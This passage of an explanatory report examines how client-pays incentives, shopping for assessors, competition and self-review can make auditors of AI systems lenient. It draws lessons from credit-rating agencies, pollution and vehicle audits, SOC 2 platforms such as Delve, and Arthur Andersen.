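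The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome bias when the result is a number that someone else can check. Unconscious bias probably has more influence when an assessor has to use judgement. Suppose a bank's chatbot may make at most five serious errors in 500 replies, and the assessor finds eight replies that are arguably serious. One of them says that a missed payment "may not always" lead to a fee. The bank's product manager, who has been friendly and helpful for three weeks, explains why several of the replies are harmless in context. The assessor could honestly accept the explanation for four of them and pass the chatbot, or accept it for only two and fail it.

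### Can reputation keep assessors honest?

Assessors often reply that their reputation is their main asset, and that no single client is worth the risk of losing it. They are claiming that R in the honesty condition is very large. Credit rating agencies made the same defence after the 2008 financial crisis. These agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back, and the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the grades.

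Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this defence with a mathematical model. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings if its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency's top grade is worth more to issuers, and its reputation can survive some damage, so it can profit from inflating ratings for a while as its reputation declines.

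To support the model, Mathis and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the share of risky American mortgage securities receiving the top grade rose in the years before the crisis. This rise is consistent with the model, but also with honest overconfidence about house prices.

Other economists are more optimistic. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley built a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them, and they attribute more of the trouble to regulators' reliance on ratings. Some distortion remains in their model because a company that buys a rating need not reveal it. Similarly, some of New York's hiring-tool auditors described clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

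Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, lost access to much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that it then eased its standards compared with its rivals and won back some of the business. The agency lost work when its reputation was damaged, so reputation did have value. But it seems to have recovered partly by becoming more lenient, which is not what the defence predicts.

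*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors in the Gujarat market did good work even under the old rules. The good auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients incurred fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The paper suggests that these auditors stayed in business by using their reputations to protect selected clients from scrutiny. If so, honest auditing was profitable because the regulator had some idea which auditors to trust, but clients were partly paying for that protection.

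Reputation works best when the relying party can tell strict assessors from lenient ones and clients care what the relying party thinks. If only clients know which assessors are lenient, reputation can make things worse, because a bank in a hurry may choose an assessor for its leniency.

### How well the argument fits AI assurance

Clients can clearly replace their assessors in most AI assurance. Even New York City, which requires an independent bias audit, lets the employer choose the auditor. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared ways of auditing advanced AI and described auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection". But they based this idealised type on research on auditing in general and did not measure how AI assessors behave.

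It is less certain how much a bad report raises the chance of losing the client. An assessor that has spent months learning how a developer trains and monitors its models is expensive to replace, which gives it some freedom to be critical, though the longer relationship may also make it more sympathetic. A bias audit that consists of calculating a few ratios is much easier to move to another firm. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily and that assessors may feel pressure to soften their conclusions, partly to keep access to future models. They do not count cases in which assessors did so.

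The share of revenue that comes from one client depends on the type of assessor. Most of Britain's specialist assurance companies are very small, so one large bank could easily provide much of a firm's income, though the government's market study does not break revenue down by client. Organisations that assess the most advanced models have only a handful of possible customers, but they live partly on philanthropy, as Brundage and colleagues point out, which should make it easier for them to lose a paying client. The big accountancy firms earn most of their money elsewhere, and under the model by Mathis and colleagues, reputation should restrain them more. However, the partner in charge of the bank's audit may still depend heavily on keeping the bank as a client.

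The third premise, that outsiders seldom expose a lenient report, is probably true of most private AI assessments, because exposure requires several things to happen. Suppose a lenient pass for the bank's chatbot has a 40% chance of leading to a failure that somebody notices. There is then a 30% chance that the failure falls within the scope of the assessment, a 50% chance that an outsider can get the full report, and a 50% chance that the outsider can show that a competent assessor would have caught the problem. The chance of exposure is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3%, just below the 3.3% at which honesty starts to pay in the earlier example. If every report were public, the chance of exposure would double to 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why publication could matter a great deal.

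Most reports are not published in full. Brundage and colleagues found relatively little public information about individual assessments of the most advanced AI, largely because contracts often restrict what assessors can disclose. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not depend on developers' fees, publishes more than most. New York requires employers to post a summary of their audits, which allowed researchers to spot an auditor that had scored imaginary applicants at random. But exposure disciplines auditors only if they lose clients as a result, and an employer that wants an easy audit might choose an auditor because it was exposed as lax.

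The evidence that AI assessors go easy on paying clients is indirect. It comes from the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, bias experiments with accountants and volunteers, and research on reputation that is mostly about credit ratings. None of this work measured how often AI assessors soften findings or whether clients leave after a harsh report. Researchers could measure such softening much as they did in Gujarat, by having a second team repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a system and comparing the results with the assessor's report.

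Repeating an assessor's tests would not reveal that the assessor had narrowed the scope to please the client. For example, an assessor that fears both losing a bank's business and being caught issuing a false pass can agree to leave late fees out of the assessment.

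## Shopping for a favourable assessor: lessons from credit ratings

A bank that dislikes one assessor's terms can ask another for better ones. Companies that sell bonds have long had the same choice among credit rating agencies. Some got flattering ratings because agencies gave in to them, but a company could get a flattering rating even if every agency was honest, by publishing only the rating it liked.

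### How issuers came to pay for their own ratings

In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railway bonds. The grades mostly summarised public information, and no regulation depended on them. Still, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors began to demand a higher return for holding it, so they evidently considered the grades informative.

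Investors originally paid for credit ratings, which worked only if subscribers did not share them. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread, the rating agencies began charging bond issuers instead. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes the resulting tension between issuers, who want high ratings because these lower their borrowing costs, and investors, who now use the ratings for free and want them to be accurate.

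Regulation then made ratings necessary whatever their quality. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of recognised agencies, which Congress and other regulators wrote into their own rules. The capital that a bank or insurer must hold against a bond came to depend on the bond's rating, and some funds cannot buy a bond that is unrated or below a certain grade, however safe their managers think it is. Bernstein and colleagues point out that ratings could strongly affect demand under these rules even if they conveyed no information about risk. The category also kept rivals out. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that it began with seven agencies, that mergers cut these to three, and that the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003.

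The users of ratings may want inflated ones too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want the extra return without holding extra capital. The furniture chain could have a similar motive. If it wants the bank's certificate mainly to show its own insurer, it has little reason to ask how strict the assessor was.

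### The mortgage securities of 2007 and 2008

Much of the agencies' growth before the financial crisis came from securities built out of other debts. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools mortgage securities or loans and sells slices of the pool. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after losses have wiped out the ones below. If the lower slices cover losses of up to 20% of the pool, the top slice is very safe as long as borrowers default independently, but much less safe if something like a nationwide fall in house prices makes them default together.

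*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to trillions of dollars of CDOs. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. When mortgage borrowers began to default in large numbers, the agencies downgraded many of these securities, and the banks that held them had to record huge losses. This happened partly because the agencies misjudged the risk. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) lists their reliance on statistical models that did not allow for many defaults at once as a main cause. But an honest mistake does not explain why issuers could so reliably get the grade they wanted.

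### Shopping among honest assessors

An issuer could ask several agencies for preliminary ratings and publish only the best. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, an issuer could hide an unwelcome rating by paying a small fee to break the contract. Bolton and colleagues note that Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that there was "a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

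In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of this practice in which every agency reports truthfully. The agencies still disagree because their estimates contain errors, and the highest of several estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Published ratings are therefore too high on average. The bias grows as products become more complex, because agencies disagree more about them. It harms investors who make no allowance for the ratings that were not published.

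The same thing can happen with the strict assessor from the earlier example, which wrongly passes 20% of inadequate chatbots. Luck alone could produce that error rate. If the assessor applies the earlier limit of five serious errors in 500 replies, a chatbot that makes serious errors in 1.6% of its replies will average eight per test but still pass about 19% of the time.

Now suppose the bank can hire up to three such assessors, each with its own sample, and keep any failures secret. A bad chatbot fails all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so its chance of a certificate rises from 20% to 49%. With ten strict assessors the chance is 89%, so together they are hardly better than the lax one, which passed 90% of bad chatbots on the first attempt.

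If all 1,000 companies in the example can try three times, nearly all the 800 adequate chatbots pass, and so do about 98 of the 200 inadequate ones. About 89% of the certificates then go to adequate chatbots, down from 95% when each company had one attempt.

The furniture chain would read a certificate very differently if it knew about the failures. An adequate chatbot fails only 2% of the time, so one that fails twice before passing is almost certainly inadequate. About 26 inadequate chatbots would pass on the third attempt, compared with fewer than one adequate chatbot on average. The chain should therefore put the chance that such a chatbot is adequate at about 1%.

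The 49% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If all three assessors ask the same questions, a chatbot that fails one will usually fail the others, and the bank gains little. If the bank finds out which assessors skip its chatbot's weak points, it can do better than 49%. An outsider who sees only the final certificate cannot tell whether the bank shopped for an assessor or repaired its chatbot after failing and tried again.

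### Catering to the client

In catering, the assessor lowers its standards to win the business. Bolton and colleagues built a model that includes both catering and shopping. An agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that inflates a rating earns the fee but damages its reputation if the investment fails, a trade-off similar to the one in the honesty condition for assessors. Some investors trust ratings completely, while others see through them. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

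Two agencies can give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer more chances to shop for a favourable rating. In the model, a single agency often serves the market better. The model also shows why rating inflation and shopping need different remedies. If issuers had to pay in advance, whatever the rating, agencies would have no reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide the ones they disliked unless disclosure were compulsory.

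Griffin and colleagues used data on 2,790 CDOs to try to tell the two practices apart. If agencies were honest and issuers shopped, a slice with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a slice with only one. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted lower yields on slices with two ratings. Yet slices with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one.

For 716 CDOs, the researchers could also see the assumptions each agency had used. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average for the same CDO, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. Even so, when both agencies rated a slice and one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too. They agreed partly because they adjusted their results outside their models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P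 adjusted its result upwards by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's adjusted its result upwards by 3.5%. An analyst might have had good reasons for an adjustment, such as information the model left out, but CDOs with larger upward adjustments later had more downgrades.

Former managers described the pressure. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got two AAA ratings anyway.

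This is good evidence of catering, but shopping probably happened as well. *Credit Rating Crisis* found more downgrades among slices with only one rating, as shopping would predict, although more than 80% of the slices it covered had two or three ratings. Its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, which may be why its findings differ. The two practices are connected, since an agency has little reason to give in to an issuer that cannot use another agency.

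Bond ratings from the 1970s provide cleaner evidence that it matters who pays. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P only in July 1974, so for four years they rated the same bonds under different arrangements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

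The study does not establish which ratings were more accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before. But Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general improvement in its methods would probably not have raised the ratings of those bonds alone.

### Competition and leniency

Companies that pay for their own assessments often want favourable ones, so competition among assessors can encourage leniency. Fitch's growth let economists study how competition affected credit ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch's share grew more, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose more and became less closely related to bond yields.

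S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, in industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Shopping does not easily explain this result, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. However, Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising, but other differences between industries could have affected their result. *Does Increased Competition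 Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for such differences in another way and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

Results from other ratings markets are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P challenged the one established agency. Griffin and colleagues cite evidence that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's corporate ratings. Egan-Jones has its own bias towards high-yield bonds, but it has no issuers to please, so it may be more willing than Fitch to contradict a generous rating.

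Vehicle emissions tests are a simpler case, because most drivers just want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, and many stations hoped to win the driver's repair business. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed.

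The effect is small, but it appeared where cheating was both profitable and possible. Nearby rivals made no difference at stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and little or none for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New stations, which needed customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones.

The effect may have been small because most of the harm had already occurred. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied vehicle inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each local market and about half the markets had only one. When a competitor entered, the share of older cars that failed the emissions test at existing stations fell from about 10% to about 5%. Air pollution in those markets rose by about 20%.

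The first competitor made the largest difference, and later ones added little. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competitors, and found almost no effect, even though readings in Chile clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits, which pointed to cheating. Assessors in a crowded market may therefore be lenient even if the link between competition and leniency there is weak. The AI assurance market is already fairly crowded, with hundreds of suppliers in the UK alone.

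### When competition reveals more

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1999 model, in which a single certifier reveals almost nothing and competition can lead to full disclosure. Suppose chatbots are worth between nothing and $100,000 to a buyer, with an average of $50,000, and only their makers know which are good. The only certifier learns each chatbot's true value but announces just that it is "certified", and charges slightly less than $50,000. Buyers assume an uncertified chatbot is worthless, so every maker pays. The certificate then carries no information, because every chatbot has one, and the certifier keeps nearly all the money buyers spend.

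A rival certifier can now offer to publish true values for a much lower fee. The makers of the best chatbots switch to it. This lowers the average value of the remaining chatbots, so the makers of the next-best chatbots switch too, and so on until almost every value is public.

Competition has this effect in Lizzeri's model because certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose and never lie. Buyers also know each certifier's policy and treat a missing certificate as bad news. Bolton and colleagues point out that rating agencies make no such commitment, so only the risk to their reputation restrains them. In their model, some investors also believe whatever rating they see, and an issuer can look at a rating before deciding whether to buy it. The furniture chain is more like those investors than Lizzeri's buyers. It sees a page or two, does not know how strict the assessor is and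 cannot tell how many other assessors the bank tried.

### Shopping for criteria, scope and timing

A company that buys AI assurance often has more freedom than a bond issuer, which can choose its rating agency but cannot ask the agency to ignore half its debts. A bank with a customer chatbot, for example, can choose between a certificate for its management system, a report on its data security and a test of the chatbot's answers. It can exclude questions about missed payments from the scope. It can also schedule the assessment before or after the developer's next update, depending on which version does better in the bank's own tests. Three assessors, three sets of criteria, two scopes and two dates give 36 combinations. Their results are far from independent, but the bank needs to pass only one.

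A company can shop for a favourable assessment without ever failing one. The bank can test its chatbot privately, find that it gives wrong answers about late fees and commission an assessment of everything else. A rule that made companies publish every assessment would catch the bank that hid two failures, but it would not reveal these wrong answers, because no assessor looked at late fees. To prevent this, the chain would have to say in advance what the assessment must cover.

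No one seems to have a good measure of how often AI companies shop in any of these ways. Auditors reported that some New York employers paid for a bias audit and did not post it. Shopping would also involve hiring a second auditor in the hope of a better result, and the published research does not count how many employers did that.

### Paying private regulators to find faults

If clients reward leniency, a government could reward assessors for each fault they find, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) concludes from a mathematical model that this would probably fail. The paper builds on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), which proposes that governments set safety targets and require AI companies to buy oversight from competing private regulators. Clark and Hadfield both had positions at OpenAI, a company that such regulators would oversee.

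A private regulator in the model is either careful or careless. A careful one spends 1 unit per company on good tests and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one spends nothing and catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers. The incentives matter most when companies behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns per company in that case under two payment schemes.

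| What the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for each company, unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | +0.2 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, a careful regulator earns no bounty when its companies all behave, so it loses the money it spent on tests. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, which teaches companies that they can be unsafe. A larger bounty could pay for good tests while many companies are still unsafe, but regulators would lose the incentive to test carefully once the companies improved. Under the second scheme, a careful regulator is paid even when there are no faults to report. Bova and colleagues add that bounties could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate faults. They also warn against a reputation system that gives the most trust to regulators who report the most violations,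 since it would work like a bounty.

The second scheme works only if someone finds out what a regulator has missed, and the model assumes that the government always does. If the government discovered only half of the misses, a careless regulator would keep half of its payments, and the government would have to pay more than 2 units per company, instead of just over 1, to make careful testing worthwhile. The government would also need some equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would have to monitor AI companies itself.

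The model also leaves out shopping for a regulator. It assigns one to each company, and the company cannot switch to a more lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. That could easily outweigh a margin of 0.2.

### Where the comparison with ratings breaks down

If AI assessors were softening their standards, it would be much harder to see than it was with credit rating agencies. Moody's and S&P graded the same bonds on matching scales, so researchers could watch one agency's ratings move towards the other's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't be ranked against a clean SOC 2 report, because the two cover different things. Even two assessors who both test chatbots may disagree about which errors are serious.

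Bonds also have a default record. It builds up slowly because many corporate bonds run for ten or twenty years, but investors eventually learn which ones failed. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think-tank that defends issuer payment, found that among the mortgage securities and CDOs of the 2008–2009 crisis, lower-rated ones had defaulted more often over ten years. That is a fair defence of the ratings as a ranking, though a correct ranking can still put far too many securities in the top grade. Nobody could test a similar claim about AI certificates, because there is no comparable record of which certified systems later failed and no agreement on what counts as failure.

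Finally, far fewer AI results are public. S&P and Moody's can rate a company's bonds without its consent because companies that sell bonds to the public also publish their accounts. In this respect AI assurance looks more like the market for CDOs, whose issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information. The bank can refuse to show its logs, and the developer can refuse access to its model. But any cardholder can use the chatbot, so a consumer group could ask it 500 questions about late fees and publish the answers without the bank's consent.

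## Selling the safeguard, the preparation and the audit together

The bank could buy its guardrail, test report and certificate from one company, or from several that send each other business, instead of shopping among assessors. The furniture chain would then be relying on self-review, in which assessors judge work that they, or firms tied to them, designed, sold or prepared.

Self-review adds two problems to the client-pays model. An assessor that gives the chatbot a failing grade may have to admit that its own product or advice was poor. The assessor may also share the builder's blind spots. Suppose a vendor knows 20 ways to trick the chatbot and builds a guardrail that stops all of them. If the vendor tests the guardrail with the same 20 tricks, it will get a perfect score. An outside tester who knows eight other tricks might get four of them through. The vendor's staff could miss all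 four even if they were honest.

The table lists the main forms. In each one, a pass gives the bank its certificate and also benefits other companies.

| Arrangement | What the assessor judges | Who else gains from a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail vendor also tests the chatbot | Its own filter | The vendor, which keeps selling the filter |
| A software platform prepares evidence and sends clients to partner auditors | Evidence from a company that sends it work | The platform, which can advertise quick passes, and the auditor, which gets more referrals |
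| An adviser later becomes the auditor | The results of its own advice | The adviser, whose advice looks sound |
| A standard-setter also sells certificates or insurance | Compliance with requirements it wrote | The standard-setter, which earns more when more companies qualify |

### Guardrail vendors that also test

Larger companies have been buying several well-known AI security start-ups that already sold both attack testing and guardrails. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, F5 bought CalypsoAI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Many banks can now get both products from companies they already use for security.

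Buying the safeguard, the preparation and the audit from one vendor is useful for a bank that wants a better chatbot. Each successful attack gives the vendor an example to train the filter on, and the same team can test the new version the next day. This is ordinary quality control, and nobody expects it to be independent. It becomes self-review when the bank sends the vendor's results to the furniture chain as proof of safety.

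The vendor's interest also changes once it makes a sale. An alarming test result helps it sell the bank a guardrail, but after the sale such a result suggests that the guardrail does not work. The bank therefore has reason to doubt both an alarming result before the sale and a reassuring one afterwards.

### What customers alleged about Delve

The best-known recent dispute about self-review concerns Delve, a start-up founded in 2023. It sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Many of its customers were AI companies, though these documents cover data security, not how an AI system behaves. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) reports that Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers.

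In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve of faking compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the software gave customers ready-made policies, minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten default risks and records of three simulated security incidents. Customers only had to accept them. Delve also allegedly marked security checks and training as complete for employees who had done neither, and had a web page advertising the customer's security ready to publish before the customer had done any work.

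DeepDelver says its employer went along with much of this, adopting policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and keeping quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the employer's security. Some customers never looked at the SOC 2 report, but others asked for the evidence behind it, and the employer lost deals because it could not provide any. The account is more believable because it embarrasses the people giving it, but they are still anonymous, unhappy customers of Delve.

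The prices were low. Delve first quoted the employer $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when it realised the employer might go to a competitor. The lower price also covered ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the employer received only an automated scan instead of the penetration test. When DeepDelver approached one of the audit firms directly, a director offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000.

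DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers had recently used one of two audit firms. Delve allegedly marketed these firms as American although they operated from India, and allegedly wrote the conclusions that the firms signed. The second allegation is much more serious, because an auditor's location is weak evidence of its quality, while a SOC 2 report is supposed to contain the auditor's own judgement.

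### What the leaked reports can show

The accusations are based largely on a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of customers' reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak, telling customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public and that it contained links to draft audit reports. But he called the accusations false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. Chio describes 493 of them as nearly identical, but DeepDelver makes the narrower claim that 493 contained the same distinctive sentence about security software. Templates are common in this work and could explain a shared sentence, but identical test results are harder to explain.

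Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover several months. All 259 said the auditor could not test how the company deleted a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 600,000. All 259 also said there had been no significant staff changes, and all contained the same sentence about security incidents, with the same word missing.

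The main weakness of this evidence is that the leaked reports were drafts, so an auditor could have done real tests later and replaced the standard text. DeepDelver gives examples of final reports that matched their drafts except for the auditor's signature, and says the others matched too. If so, the auditors either got the same results at hundreds of companies or signed conclusions that did not depend on their tests. Some drafts contained conclusions before the customer had even described its business.

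Delve denies wrongdoing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's position that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditor and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. A template for board minutes becomes false evidence if someone files it as the record of a meeting that never happened. The dispute is therefore partly about what Delve encouraged its customers to do with the templates and what the auditors checked afterwards, neither of which can be established from the leaked text.

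Delve's backers reacted quickly. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, asked Delve to leave its programme, according to Particle.news' *Y Combinator Drops Delve After Allegations Over Open-Source Code and Compliance Claims*. Insight Partners, a large investor, removed references to its investment and then restored a blog post about it. These decisions don't establish whether the audits were sound, especially since the backers may also have been reacting to DeepDelver's accusation that Delve had passed off another company's open-source software as its own. Delve's founders said that a malicious actor had bought access to the company's data and taken it.

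In May 2026 Chio still described the allegations as unproven. An IANS adviser warned that if the reports were invalid, some customers could face penalties under American health-privacy law or European data-protection law. An accountant who signs a fabricated report could also face discipline, and anyone who signs as an accountant without a licence breaks state law.

### What ordinary incentives explain

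Inventing evidence would be fraud, but much of the other conduct could happen without a conspiracy. A month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software companies that promised SOC 2 results within weeks or even hours. Many sent clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. An auditor at Schellman, a larger firm, complained that any five reports from such a network would be identical except for the client's logo. The accountants quoted in the article compete with these networks, so they have an interest in making cheap reports look bad. The software companies say they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

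Referrals make an honest report more expensive for the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $500 in profit on each report, and a platform sends it 300 clients a year. Losing one client costs the auditor $500 a year, but losing the platform costs $150,000 a year. If failing a client raises the chance of losing the platform by just five percentage points, an honest report costs the auditor $7,500 on average, or 15 times its profit on the report. In the honesty condition, V is then the value of all the platform's referrals.

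The platform has a similar problem. It competes on speed and may have told the client to expect a pass, so an auditor who asks for more evidence makes the customer unhappy. Even if nobody proposes anything dishonest, the platform can send the next client to a less demanding auditor. Over time it may end up with auditors who accept a screenshot of one laptop's settings without asking whether the other laptops have the same settings.

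The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which represents accountants and owns the SOC 2 trademark, has issued guidance on these relationships. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists several arrangements that threaten an auditor's independence:

- depending on one platform for many referrals
- accepting a deadline that the platform has set without regard to the work needed
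- letting the platform sell the audit as part of a package and set the fee
- paying the platform for access to evidence

The guidance also warns that advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules, even if the software company does the advertising. An auditor who cannot remove a serious threat should decline the work.

The AICPA has also changed the instructions for peer review, in which accountants from one firm check another firm's work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs may now compare about five SOC 2 files from different partners. A single file is often not enough, because a standard report can look reasonable on its own. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for different clients, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional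 standards.

This check could catch the sort of copying that DeepDelver alleges. It would be less effective against an auditor who varies the wording but never questions a client's evidence, and it covers only accountants who take part in peer review. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that most SOC reports are sound. The AICPA has a stake in the reputation of SOC reports, and there is no public measure of how many are poor.

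### Arthur Andersen and the limits on other services

Accountancy had a similar dispute 25 years ago. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron in 2000. For some years Andersen had also handled Enron's internal audits, so its external audit of the company relied partly on checks its own staff had designed. The firm shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

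Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year for its audit, so losing the client would have been expensive even without the consulting fees. Many people blamed those fees for Andersen's failure to stand up to Enron, and the fees may have contributed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from providing certain other services to that company, including keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit and acting as its management. The auditor may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. These limits apply to audits of public companies' accounts, so they do not prevent an AI security company from testing a guardrail that it sold.

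Research is mixed on whether audits suffer when auditors also sell their clients other services. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. But a year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed that the evidence depended heavily on how researchers measured fees and manipulation.

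Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned higher fees from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found no consistent connection between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for information systems or internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned. Corrections were less common at companies that bought tax services from their auditors and more common at those that bought unspecified services.

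So an assessor that sells something else to its client does not necessarily do worse work. The tax result suggests that knowledge from one service can improve another, although better-run companies may just buy more tax advice. But the comparison with AI assurance is limited, because shareholders can sue a public company's auditor for large sums, while a cardholder who loses a late fee is unlikely to sue anyone. A guardrail vendor that runs the tests is also checking its own product, whereas most of these auditors were checking accounts that the client's staff had prepared.

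RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) objects to audit firms that have financial stakes in the platforms that build the controls those firms certify. RISCPoint sells compliance services itself, so it gains if customers distrust the cheaper platforms.

### AIUC, which links a standard, tests and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) openly combines several of these roles. It describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor for the AIUC-1 standard, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

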